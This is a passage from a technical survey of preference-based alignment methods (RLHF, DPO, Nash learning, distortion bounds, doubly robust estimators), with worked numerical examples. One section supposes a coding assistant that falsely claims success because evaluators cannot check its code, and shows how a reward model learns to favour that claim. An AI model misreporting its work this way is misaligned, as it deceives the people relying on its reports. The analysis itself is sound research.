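- **More samples.** Adding prompts nearly tripled the data for the second stage but hardly changed the win rate.
- **More varied data for the reward model.** The two-stage version still improved on DPO's policy when all the comparisons came from one policy.
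- **Better generalization.** The separate reward model predicted held-out comparisons from the same distribution more accurately than a reward computed from token probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward was the least accurate. The same order appeared when they used each reward to pick the best of many new summaries.

The last finding shows that the problem is in the reward DPO learns, but not why that reward is worse. Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. On this view, the reward model quickly finds a simple function that fits the data, and RLHF's second stage considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO has to search among all policies. As evidence that judging is simple, they report that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and that a much larger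 one did not do discernibly better.

They also predicted that RLHF's advantage would disappear if writing and judging were equally hard. The advantage was only about 1 percentage point for two-word summaries. It vanished when they replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for overlap with a human-written summary. An extra pass of DPO still raised that score slightly, so the policy had not reached a ceiling. However, RLHF may have lost its advantage under ROUGE-L because the learned reward was poor, since the score depends on a human summary that the reward model does not see.

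These experiments support the view that a reward is easier to learn than a policy, at least for summaries, but they don't show that Π excludes π*. Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference to limited data and expect it to vanish with enough comparisons, whereas a policy class that is too small would leave a permanent gap. The difference stays at 10 to 12 points as the data grow. They think this is because the policy needs far more comparisons than the dataset contains, but results from their largest dataset are also consistent with a permanent gap.

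A third possibility is that both classes are large enough but gradient descent finds a worse implicit reward than the policy class allows. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Razin and others in which DPO learned the reward less well than RLHF did. The experiments used Gemma, Qwen and Llama models trained on UltraFeedback and a mathematics dataset. Shi and colleagues also mention *Why is your language model a poor implicit reward model?*, a study of the learning dynamics by Razin and others. If training is the cause, a larger policy class or more comparisons might not remove the difference.

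## When no reward function fits the preferences

The comparison of RLHF and DPO assumed that some reward function generates people's choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. If that is false, enlarging F or Π does not help, because there is no r* for the larger class to contain. Sometimes no reward function matches the choices. In other cases one matches them perfectly, but developers would not want to maximize it.

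### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose people prefer response A to B 70 percent of the time, B to C 70 percent of the time, and C to A 70 percent of the time. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the fitted rewards are equal. This is because relabeling A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the data unchanged, and the loss has only one minimizer up to a shift, so that minimizer must give all three responses the same reward. The model therefore predicts 50 percent for every pair. Its log loss per comparison is 0.082 higher than that of the true probabilities, however many comparisons there are, and RLHF and DPO both return π_ref.

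Equal rewards are a reasonable summary of a cycle, but the fit produces them only when each pair is compared equally often. If A and B are compared ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted rewards are 0.36 for A, 0 for C and −0.36 for B. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the learned policy gives A 97 percent of the time. People would prefer C to this policy's responses 69 percent of the time.

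Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when each person is consistent. Suppose a third of people assign rewards 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C respectively, another third assign them to B, C and A, and the last third to C, A and B. Each person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In the pooled data, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 52.7 percent of the time.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, prove that policies can also form a cycle when a true reward exists and annotators always choose the response with the higher reward. For example, one policy might produce responses with rewards of 2, 4 or 9, a second 1, 6 or 8, and a third 3, 5 or 7, each equally often. The first policy then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of nine pairings, although all three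 have an average reward of 5. Xu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a policy with a higher expected reward wins by a margin at least proportional to the difference in expected reward.

### Annotators who disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The minority who need the grant care about it a great deal. Suppose the rewards are as follows:

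| Group | Share of annotators | Reward for grant information | Reward for other advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Lower income | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Average | | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Information about grants has the higher average reward. But under the Bradley–Terry model, only 26.9 percent of the first group and nearly all of the second choose it, or 41.5 percent overall. The fitted reward is therefore 0.34 higher for the other advice. At β = 0.1, with a uniform reference policy, the learned policy gives the other advice 97 percent of the time.

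The fitted model matches these choice rates perfectly, because one difference in reward can produce any choice rate for a single pair. A test of fit would therefore not reveal a problem. Once a preference is strong, making it stronger barely changes the choice rate. If the second group valued the grant information at 100 instead of 10, the average would rise to 20, but the overall choice rate would rise by only 0.001 percentage points.

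Calling 2.0 better than 0.8 also assumes that different people's units of reward are comparable and that the average is what matters, two assumptions that no set of comparisons can establish.

### Context hidden from the learner

Hidden context is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It can include the annotator's income, the criterion in the labeling instructions, the date, or a momentary lapse of attention. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who use the term, prove that if all pairs appear equally often in the comparison data and the reward class is unrestricted, the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average chance of winning a comparison.

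The reason is visible in the derivative of the loss. At the minimum, every response a satisfies

Σ_b σ( r̃(a) − r̃(b) ) = Σ_b P*(a ≻ b),

where b runs over all responses and the term b = a is 1/2 on both sides. The left side is the same increasing function of r̃(a) for every a, so the response with the larger sum of win rates has the larger fitted reward.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count can fail to select a response that beats every other one head to head. Suppose 51 percent of people rank A first, B second and C third, 49 percent rank B first, C second and A third, and everyone always chooses the response they rank higher. A wins 51 percent of its comparisons with B and with C. But B wins 49 percent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so B gets the highest reward. B may well be the better choice, since nearly half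 the people rank A last, but developers who fit a reward model make that decision without discussing it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that a response's Borda count is its average percentile, meaning the share of responses it beats in each hidden context, averaged over contexts. In one of their simulations, each response has a number a between 0 and 1. Responses with a below 0.8 are worth a in every context, and the others are worth 2a in half of the contexts and nothing in the rest, so every response has an average utility of a. Yet the response with a = 0.7 has a Borda count of 0.8, while the one with a = 0.9 has a Borda count of 0.5. The rewards they fitted followed Borda count.

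Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted reward ranks responses by average utility if each response's utility deviates from its average by independent noise that has the same distribution for every response and meets mild conditions. In the college example this condition fails because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about the other advice. The researchers also prove that, in general, no deterministic method can recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. In their model each person always picks the response they value more, so multiplying one group's utilities by ten changes the averages but not the data.

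They tested the effect on a public dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Some prompts were designed to elicit harmful answers, and the jailbreak rate in the table is the share of these for which the reward model scores the harmful answer above a safe one. Accuracy is how often the model matches annotators' judgments of helpfulness on other prompts.

| Training data | Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
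|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | distributional, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model predicts a range of utilities for each response instead of a single number, and the cautious version scores a response by the bottom 1 percent of that range. Without this scoring rule, the model's jailbreak rate was 32.1 percent, so the benefit came from lowering the scores of responses on which the labels conflict. The method's loss assumes that the utilities of two compared responses are independent draws, although the same annotator judged both.

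### What evaluators cannot see

Hidden context is information that evaluators have and the learner lacks, but evaluators can also lack information about the response itself. Suppose a coding assistant has failed at a task. It can admit this, which has a true reward of 1, or claim success, which has a true reward of 0. The evaluator does not run the code, believes such claims 90 percent of the time, and would give a real success a reward of 3. The evaluator therefore assigns a claim of success an expected reward of 2.7. If evaluators choose by expected reward, they prefer the false claim to the admission 85 percent of the time, and the reward model learns to score the false claim 1.7 higher.

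Again the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, and more comparisons only make the estimate of the wrong reward more precise. In the college example, recording who made each choice could fix the problem because developers can collect that missing information. Here the choices contain no information about whether the code worked, so the only remedy is to show evaluators more.

### A wrong link function

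In the mildest failure, a true reward r* exists and only the logistic formula is wrong. The choice probability is instead Φ(r*(y₁) − r*(y₂)) for some other increasing function Φ, called the link. A response with a higher true reward is then more likely to be chosen over any given alternative, so it has a higher Borda count. The fitted ranking is therefore correct if all pairs are compared equally often and the reward class is unrestricted.

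The sizes of the rewards are still wrong. In the earlier example, where people have rewards 2, 1 and 0 but press the wrong button one time in ten, the fitted rewards are 0.74 apart instead of 1. Dividing the rewards by 1.36 has the same effect as multiplying β by 1.36, so at β = 0.1 the learner returns the policy that is optimal for β = 0.136. Tuning β would correct this. If F is too small, or the developers choose pairs unevenly, the ranking can be wrong as well.

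### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a method can lose when people's preferences differ. They assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities u between 0 and 1, and chooses y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(B(u(y₁) − u(y₂))), where B is again the largest possible reward. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any allowed policy achieves, divided by the average utility of the learned policy, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited data.

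If each person makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (B/2) · (1 + e^(−B))/(1 − e^(−B)),

which is about B/2 when B is large. The proof constructs a population whose comparisons contain no information. Take B = 4.6, at which a person picks the worst possible response over the best one 1 percent of the time. Let 2.3 percent of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, and let the rest value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. These numbers balance, so every pair splits evenly. The average utility of a is 0.0229 and that of the others is 0.0098, a ratio of 2.34, but no method can tell which response is a. With many responses, it will rarely guess right.

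Several comparisons from each person could reveal who belongs to the minority. Gölz and colleagues extend the lower bound to this setting only for methods that give low probability to a response that loses to every other response. RLHF and Nash learning both give such a response low probability when there is no KL constraint.

For RLHF without a KL constraint, they prove an upper bound of D²:

| B | Unavoidable distortion D | Upper bound for RLHF, D² |
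|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

They also show that RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about B for large B, twice the distortion that no method can avoid. In the college example, B is 10, and always giving the other advice has a distortion of 2.0/0.8 = 2.5.

A limit on the KL divergence from π_ref makes RLHF's worst case grow exponentially in B. The construction that shows this has three responses, a, b and c. At B = 10, suppose one person in 5,000 values b at 1 and the other two responses at 0, while everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The average utility of a is then 500 times that of b. But b beats c 2.5 times in 10,000, while a beats c only 2.2 times, because the few people who value b almost always choose it over c. If nearly all the comparisons involve c, the fitted reward is therefore higher for b than for a. Suppose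 also that π_ref gives a and b about equally often and c almost never. The KL limit keeps c rare, so RLHF moves nearly all the probability to b.

The construction depends on a severe mismatch between the comparisons, which c dominates, and π_ref, which hardly ever produces c. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the compared responses come from π_ref, the usual setup in the theory. If developers choose the two responses jointly instead of independently, the distortion is unbounded for every B. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in these results because the paper places no restriction on F or Π.

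### Maximizing a win rate instead of a reward

One reply is to define the goal directly in terms of choice probabilities. Azar and others (2024) propose a family of objectives that, as Gölz and colleagues describe it, maximize the expected value of some function of the win rate. With a KL penalty, and with the win rate itself as that function, the objective is

E[ P*(y ≻ y′ | x) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

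with y from π and y′ from a fixed distribution μ. This is the objective behind IPO, the variant of DPO with a squared loss.

The objective is well defined for any P*, including a cyclic one, so it doesn't require assuming that a reward explains people's choices. It has the same form as J, with r* replaced by w(x, y), the average win rate of y against responses from μ. The best policy is therefore proportional to π_ref exp(w/β). Proving that the learner finds this policy still requires policy realizability, but now Π must contain the policy that is optimal for w instead of the one that is optimal for r*.

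Because w measures Borda count, the target also has Borda count's weaknesses. It depends on μ and gives no extra weight to strong preferences. In the college example, with μ uniform and β = 0.1, the best policy gives the other advice 70 percent of the time. That figure is below RLHF's 97 percent only because win rates lie closer together than rewards do, and a smaller β would raise it.

### Nash learning

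A fixed μ can be a poor choice of opponent. Munos and others, in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), let the opponent adapt. Two policies play a game with the value

V(π₁, π₂) = P*(π₁ ≻ π₂) − β KL(π₁‖π_ref) + β KL(π₂‖π_ref),

where P*(π₁ ≻ π₂) is the chance that people prefer a response from π₁ to one from π₂. The first player maximizes V and the second minimizes it. Munos and others prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives the reason, which is that the KL terms make V strictly concave in π₁ and strictly convex in π₂.

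Both players use the same policy at the equilibrium. Call it π_N. Since it is the best reply to itself, the closed form for the regularized problem gives

π_N(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( P*(y ≻ π_N | x)/β ).

The win rate against π_N itself replaces the reward. In the three-way cycle with a uniform reference, π_N gives each response a third of the time, and no response beats it more than half the time. This holds even if the developers sampled the pairs unevenly, as long as they estimate each win rate accurately.

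The suboptimality gap changes its meaning too. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, use the duality gap,

max over π₁ of V(π₁, π) − min over π₂ of V(π, π₂).

The gap is zero at π_N, and a gap of 0.1 means the strongest opponent wins 55 percent of the time after the penalties. Ye and others, in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), similarly aim for a policy that no opponent can beat by more than ε. A small gap does not imply a high average utility. In the college example without a KL penalty, the equilibrium always gives the other advice, because that advice wins 58.5 percent of comparisons.

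If each person does follow their own Bradley–Terry model, Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of exactly D, the best possible. The proof is short. On the relevant range σ lies between a straight line with slope L = 1/4 and one with slope ℓ = (σ(B) − 1/2)/B, so for any two utilities u and v,

σ( B(u − v) ) − 1/2 ≤ B( L u − ℓ v ).

When a KL limit replaces the penalty, the Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over people and responses then gives 0 ≤ L U_N − ℓ U_best, where U_N and U_best are the average utilities of the two policies. So U_best/U_N is at most L/ℓ = D. This bound holds for any π_ref and any KL limit.

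Nash learning does not assume that a reward function exists or, as Chen and colleagues did earlier, that some policy wins at least half its comparisons against every other. Its realizability assumptions concern the preference model instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Munos and others treat this model as known, while Ye and others assume it belongs to a finite class. The second assumption is preference realizability, P* ∈ 𝒫, where the preferences in 𝒫 need not come from rewards. Such a class is larger than one built from rewards, and a learner needs accurate win rates for pairs of responses rather than scores for single responses.

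Whether an equilibrium exists also depends on the policy class. Suppose Π contains only three policies, which always give A, B and C respectively. In the cycle, each of them loses to another one 70 percent of the time, so without a KL penalty the game has no equilibrium within Π. The proof by Gölz and colleagues requires the set of allowed policies to be convex, and they assume a class expressive enough to be optimal for each prompt separately.

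Nan and colleagues do restrict Π, and they avoid estimating a preference model. Their method updates the policy in steps, and the ideal update from π with step size η is

π_next(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y|x)^(ηβ) · exp( η P*(y ≻ π | x) ).

They assume that Π contains π_N and also π_next for every π in Π that is not very close to π_N. Like completeness for value functions, this assumption is stronger than requiring Π to contain the target, and it can stop holding when Π is enlarged. They show that even under this assumption, the number of samples a standard iterative method needs can grow exponentially with 1/β. In their example with β = 0.01, the method fails with 90 percent probability until it has drawn about 1.8 billion samples. Their own method explores deliberately and avoids this exponential dependence.

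Another way to do better is to give the policy the hidden context. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets the policy depend on which of several overlapping groups a user belongs to. With one comparison per user, it guarantees that no single fixed policy within the KL limit beats the learned one within any group by more than an error that shrinks like 1/√(np), where p is the group's share of users. If individuals follow the Bradley–Terry model, each group's distortion is then at most D in the limit, and close to 1 if nearly all its members share a favorite response that the KL limit allows. In the college example, a policy given each student's income could reach an average reward of 2.8, compared with 2.0 for the best single response.

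In their experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's average distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. They simulated the comparisons from the ratings, so the experiment does not test whether real choices follow the model. The method moves the assumption to the groups, which developers must define in advance and observe both in training and in use.

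### Learning the link function

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, keeps a true reward but lets the link Φ be any unknown increasing function. If π* ∈ Π, the closed form turns reward differences into differences of log-ratios, and the choice probabilities become

P*(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = Ψ( h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂) ), where h = log(π*/π_ref) and Ψ(u) = Φ(βu).

DPO fixes Ψ in advance as a logistic function, whereas Kallus estimates it together with the policy. Kallus's model is semiparametric, meaning that it combines a structured part, h, with an unrestricted curve, Ψ.

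Since Ψ is unrestricted, the data do not determine the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward and stretching Φ to match leaves all choices unchanged. Kallus therefore replaces the penalty with a limit on the KL divergence. The policy with the highest expected reward under this limit does not depend on the reward's scale, so it is enough to learn h up to a positive factor and a shift for each prompt.

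One of his estimators tries every increasing Ψ for each policy and keeps the best fit. He proves that it converges but gives no rate. Another estimates Ψ by a smooth regression of the choices on the differences in h, and its error in h shrinks like √(log n/n) for simple classes. A third avoids estimating Ψ by ranking pairs of responses, so that pairs in which y₁ won get a larger difference in h than pairs in which y₁ lost.

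These guarantees also require that any two policies in Π that order all pairs the same way have the same h up to scale and shift. This can easily fail when each prompt has only two responses. It is plausible with three or more, because the difference between the first and third responses must equal the sum of the other two differences, and stretching the scale unevenly would break that equality.

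The method does not require a known link, but it depends entirely on π* ∈ Π, because the formula above is derived from that assumption. It also requires the same Ψ for every prompt and pair, which rules out cycles. In the three-way cycle, all three win rates are 70 percent, so the three differences in h would have to be equal. But the differences also sum to zero, so each would be zero and every win rate would be 50 percent. Like DPO, the method does not detect the problem in the college example. Other estimators keep the link fixed and are designed to tolerate limited departures from it.

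Kallus tested the estimators on simulated choices with a link that ranged from logistic to nearly flat in the middle. At the flat extreme, the simulated choice is the better response 56 percent of the time when the rewards differ by 1 and 94 percent of the time when they differ by 2. With 1,000 comparisons, DPO's expected reward fell as the link became flatter, while the regression estimator did best throughout. Kallus built the true reward from a policy in the class, so π* ∈ Π held.

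In a small experiment with a Qwen3 language model and a reward model used in place of r*, DPO again performed worse as the link function moved further from the logistic. The most stable alternative was a version of the ranking estimator that uses a logistic loss to make training easier, but the convergence theorem for the exact ranking estimator does not cover this version.

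## Guarantees that do not need exact realizability

A learner can still be guaranteed to do about as well as its class allows when the true reward or the best policy lies outside that class. Several recent results give guarantees like this, though most still assume a weaker form of realizability.

### Competing with the best policy in the class

A best-in-class guarantee drops π* as the benchmark and uses the best member of Π instead:

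J(π̂) ≥ max over π in Π of J(π) − ε_n,

where ε_n is the estimation error and shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. An oracle inequality is a weaker and more common promise:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ K · min over π in Π of [ J(π*) − J(π) ] + ε_n.

The "oracle" is someone who knows r* and picks the best policy in Π. At K = 1, the two statements are the same. For larger K, the learner may lose up to K times as much as the oracle, however much data it has.

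Suppose the best policy in Π loses 0.02, on a scale where the worst possible loss is 1. As the estimation error ε_n goes to zero, the inequality bounds the learner's loss by 0.02 when K = 1, by 0.34 when K = 17, and by 2 when K = 100, which guarantees nothing. A faster rate wouldn't lower these bounds, because it only affects ε_n. If ε_n is 1/√n, it is already 0.01 at 10,000 comparisons, so K matters far more than the rate here.

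Some earlier results are oracle inequalities for prediction error. In the regression problem of Amortila and colleagues, least squares multiplies the squared approximation error by the density ratio, while their estimator multiplies it by 17. In misspecified linear bandits, the unsquared approximation error is multiplied by about √d.

DPO satisfies no oracle inequality for J with a fixed K. In the earlier example with rewards 1, 1 and 0, DPO stays at the uniform policy, although the class contains a nearly optimal policy when β is small. DPO loses nearly 50 times as much as the best policy in the class at β = 0.01, and nearly 500 times as much at β = 0.001.

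A simple method for K = 1 is to estimate the values of all policies in Π to within ε simultaneously, then pick the policy with the highest estimate. The chosen policy's value is at most ε below its estimate, and the best policy's estimate is at most ε below its value, so the chosen policy's value is at most 2ε below that of the best policy in Π. The hard part is getting accurate estimates for all of Π from responses sampled from π_ref.

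### A yardstick defined by the loss

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, choose a benchmark that depends on the training loss instead of on J. They study methods that minimize the average of ℓ(ω z_π) over the comparisons, with

z_π = log( π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ) − log( π(y′|x)/μ(y′|x) ).

Here ω is 1 if the person chose y and −1 if they chose y′, and μ is a base policy. DPO uses the logistic loss with μ = π_ref, IPO uses a squared loss with the same μ, and other variants leave μ out, which is equivalent to making it uniform.

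Their yardstick, π_yard, is a policy in Π that minimizes the expected loss on every pair, not just on average, so it doesn't depend on how often each pair occurs. For DPO with Bradley–Terry preferences, π_yard is π*, so assuming it exists is the same as assuming policy realizability. Without the base policy, π_yard is proportional to exp(r*/β).

For the squared loss (βz − 1)², the best value on a pair is βz = 2P* − 1, where P* is the probability that people prefer y. Any policy's values must add up across responses, but under the Bradley–Terry model the best values usually don't. With rewards 2, 1 and 0, the best value is 0.462 between the first and second responses and 0.462 between the second and third. These sum to 0.924, but the best value between the first and third is 0.762, so no policy in any class can match all three. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the preference model behind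 the squared loss is less realistic than Bradley–Terry.

Their main theorem bounds the average of KL(π_yard‖π̂) by a quantity of order √(Cε/c). The excess loss ε is the expected loss of π̂ minus that of π_yard. The curvature c measures how sharply the loss rises as z moves away from its best value. The coverage constant C limits how much larger the squared error in log-probabilities can be under π_yard than on the data. The proof uses curvature to show that a small excess loss implies a small error on the data, and then uses coverage to bound the error on the responses of π_yard. A calculation with the normalizing constants then bounds the divergence.

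An appendix relaxes the assumption, requiring only that some policy in Π come within ε′ of the lowest possible expected loss on every pair and that the loss be strongly curved everywhere. The bound becomes of order √(C(ε + 2ε′)/c), so poor coverage (large C) and weak curvature (small c) amplify the approximation error ε′ as well as ε. With C = 100 and ε′ = 0.0001, the part of the bound that remains with unlimited data is about 0.1 if c = 2 and about 5.5 if c = 0.00066, ignoring constant factors. Both values of c come from the paper's experiment.

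The square root also makes the bound shrink slowly. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the excess loss falls like 1/√n, so the bound on the divergence falls like n^(−1/4), and using a hundred times as many comparisons shrinks it only about threefold. This divergence is also in the opposite direction from the one in the KL identity, where the gap is β KL(π̂‖π*). Suppose π* gives a bad response once in 10¹² samples and π̂ gives it 1 percent of the time, while the two agree otherwise. Then KL(π*‖π̂) is 0.01, but KL(π̂‖π*) is 0.22.

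The experiment fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarize Reddit posts, using the logistic and squared losses, each with either π_ref or a uniform policy as the base. A Gemini model compared the summaries with those of the initial policy. Both logistic versions improved for about 2,000 training steps and then collapsed. Both squared versions improved at a similar rate and stayed good until training ended at 20,000 steps. With the squared loss, π_ref was a slightly but consistently better base than the uniform policy.

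By the end of training, the logistic loss had an average z of about 73 and a measured curvature of 0.00066, while the squared loss had an average z of about 5 and a measured curvature of 2. The curvatures appear to leave out a factor of β², and including it would widen the difference. At β = 0.1, z = 73 means the policy predicts the recorded choice with 99.9 percent confidence.

These results agree with the theorem, but overfitting could explain them too. When each pair has one label, a flexible policy can always lower the logistic loss by increasing z, whereas the squared loss penalizes it for overshooting. The experiment didn't vary how well the class could represent the target, so it supports the part of the theorem about curvature but not the part about approximation error.

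### Constrained preference optimization

Yang and colleagues start from a property of π* that could look like a defect. Write ρ(π) for log( π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) ), which is positive when π gives the preferred response more often than the rejected one. The closed form implies

ρ(π*) = ρ(π_ref) + ( r*(x, y_w) − r*(x, y_l) )/β.

If π_ref gives the rejected response 1,000 times as often as the preferred one, the reward difference is 0.5 and β = 0.1, then ρ(π*) = −6.9 + 5 = −1.9. The optimal policy therefore still gives the rejected response about seven times as often as the preferred one.

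If Π contains π* and the data are sufficient, DPO and RLHF both return π*, even when π* prefers the worse response. The paper argues that the two methods are equivalent only if ρ(π*) is positive on every recorded pair, but the derivation of DPO doesn't use the sign of ρ(π*). The constraint that the paper adds is therefore not needed for equivalence, and it changes the goal of training.

The new goal is to maximize J subject to ρ(π) ≥ γ on every recorded pair, for some γ above 0. To avoid needing a reward model, Yang and colleagues turn this into a loss called E-CPOC, which is the DPO loss with βΦ subtracted from the difference in implicit reward, where

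Φ = (1/τ) log( 1 + exp( τ(γ − ρ(π_ref)) ) ).

For large τ, Φ is close to γ − ρ(π_ref) when that difference is positive and close to zero otherwise, so the correction is large where π_ref strongly favors the rejected response.

Their theorem states that the learned ρ is close to the target value ρ_target = ρ(π_ref) + Φ + (reward difference)/β on every recorded pair, and that this target is at least as high as the ρ of the constrained optimum. They call this an equivalence, but it is a one-sided bound, and the target can be far higher than the optimum's ρ. With the numbers above and γ = 0.5, the constrained optimum gives the better response 1.6 times as often as the worse one, while the E-CPOC target gives it about 245 times as often.

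The error bound has three parts:

- **Approximation.** The paper assumes that the best-fitting policy in Π is within ε_approx of the target on every recorded pair. This is a condition on what maximum likelihood finds, not just on what Π contains, and a fit can miss an accurate member of its class.
- **Optimization.** If the training loss is within ε_loss of its minimum, this part is √(2Nε_loss/(β²κ₀)), where N is the number of pairs and κ₀ is the smallest slope of σ at the fitted choice probabilities. With N = 10,000, β = 0.1 and κ₀ = 0.1, keeping it below 1 requires a training loss within 0.00000005 of the minimum. At a fixed ε_loss, more data make the bound worse.
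- **Estimation.** The paper takes the observed choice rate for each pair to be within order 1/√N of the true rate. That requires many labels for the same pair. With one label, the observed rate is 0 or 1 however many other pairs there are.

The proof also has a more basic gap. It relies on the log loss being lowest when the predicted choice probabilities equal the true ones, which holds if the predictions for "A wins" and "B wins" add up to 1. In E-CPOC, the margin depends on which response won, and these predictions add up to less than 1.

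An example shows that the guarantee can fail. People prefer A to B 52.5 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.1. The reference policy produces B 1,000 times as often as A, with β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and a large τ. According to the theorem, ρ should be above 1.5, in favor of A. But even with unlimited comparisons and an unrestricted policy, the E-CPOC loss is lowest at ρ = −2.0, where the policy produces B about seven times as often as A. The original constraints also contradict each other because the data contain wins for both responses, so one constraint requires ρ ≥ 0.5 and the other ρ ≤ −0.5.

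The theorem would need every recorded choice to favor the better response, but it also assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which people sometimes choose the worse one. Even where the bound holds, it covers only log-ratios between responses in the dataset, not J.

CPO is a softer version that rewards high ρ without requiring it. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it won 32.6 percent of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 28.9 percent for DPO, and 25.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2, against 24.6 percent for DPO. CPO may well be useful, but the E-CPOC theorem doesn't explain its results.

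### Adding a second model

Statisticians estimating a treatment's effect often combine two models, one of who receives the treatment and one of the outcome, so that the estimate is right if either model is. Such estimators are called doubly robust. Two papers adapt this idea to human feedback, and their methods protect against different errors.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO) in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*. VRPO trains the usual reward-based model with help from a richer auxiliary model of preferences, which need not come from a reward. Its loss takes the ordinary loss on the recorded choice, subtracts the expected loss on the same pair under the auxiliary model, and adds the expected loss under that model on fresh pairs from π_ref. If π_ref is correct, the two extra terms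 have the same mean, so they cancel in expectation.

Their double robustness theorem says that the true weights minimize the expected loss if either π_ref or the auxiliary model is correct. But the theorem also assumes that the main model is correctly specified, in which case the ordinary loss already has the right minimizer. The result therefore shows that the extra terms preserve this minimizer, but it doesn't cover a reward class that lacks r*.

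VRPO can reduce variance when the main model is wrong. In that case, the model's estimate depends partly on which pairs happened to enter the sample, and averaging over fresh pairs removes this source of noise. In the earlier example of a misspecified slope, where 90 percent of pairs differed by 1 in the feature and the others by 5, a perfect auxiliary model would cut the variance by about a quarter, but the slope would still converge to the same wrong value. If the main model is correct, VRPO does not reduce the variance.

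Ye and colleagues express this in terms of expected reward. The expected gap is the gap of the pseudo-true model, which is the same with and without VRPO, plus a term proportional to the variance and a remainder of order n^(−3/2). This expansion omits the slope of the expected reward at the pseudo-true model, which is usually not zero when the model is wrong. The product of that slope and the estimator's bias, which is of order 1/n, would be as large as the variance term, so the theorem's additional regularity conditions would have to rule it out. On a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, evaluators preferred VRPO's responses to those of the baselines 77 to 81 percent of the time.

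Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, go further and avoid the reward altogether. Their method, DRPO, maximizes the policy's win rate against π_ref, with a KL penalty. For each comparison it computes

½ Σ_a E[ P̂(y ≻ y_a) ] + ½ ( π(y₁)/π̂_ref(y₁) − π(y₂)/π̂_ref(y₂) ) · ( o − P̂(y₁ ≻ y₂) ),

where y comes from π, a is 1 or 2, o is 1 if the person chose y₁ and 0 otherwise, P̂ is an estimated preference model and π̂_ref is an estimate of the policy that wrote the data. (The prompt is left out.) The first part trusts the preference model. The second corrects it by the difference between the actual choice and the prediction, weighted by how much more often π gives each response than π̂_ref does.

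The expected error of this estimate is a product. If P̂(y₁ ≻ y₂) and P̂(y₂ ≻ y₁) add up to 1, it equals

E[ ( π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁) − π(y₁)/π̂_ref(y₁) ) · ( P̂(y₁ ≻ y₂) − P*(y₁ ≻ y₂) ) ],

with both responses from the true π_ref. It is zero if either factor is zero, so DRPO needs P̂ = P* or π̂_ref = π_ref, but not both.

If both models are wrong, the correction can reduce the bias or increase it. When the estimated ratios are 20 percent too low, the bias is a fifth of what it would be without the correction. When they are three times their true values on the responses that π generates, the bias is twice what it would be without the correction and has the opposite sign. This is a real risk for text because errors compound across tokens. If the estimated probability of each token is 1.1 percent too low, the estimated probability of a 100-token response is too low by a factor of 3.

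Developers who sampled the responses from their own model know π_ref exactly. DRPO then estimates win rates without assuming anything about people's preferences, and it can follow the recipe for K = 1. If the estimates are accurate for every policy in Π at once, the learned policy has nearly the best penalized win rate in Π, even if Π does not contain the best policy overall. However, Xu and colleagues point out that some datasets come from a different model or a mixture of models, in which case π_ref has to be estimated.

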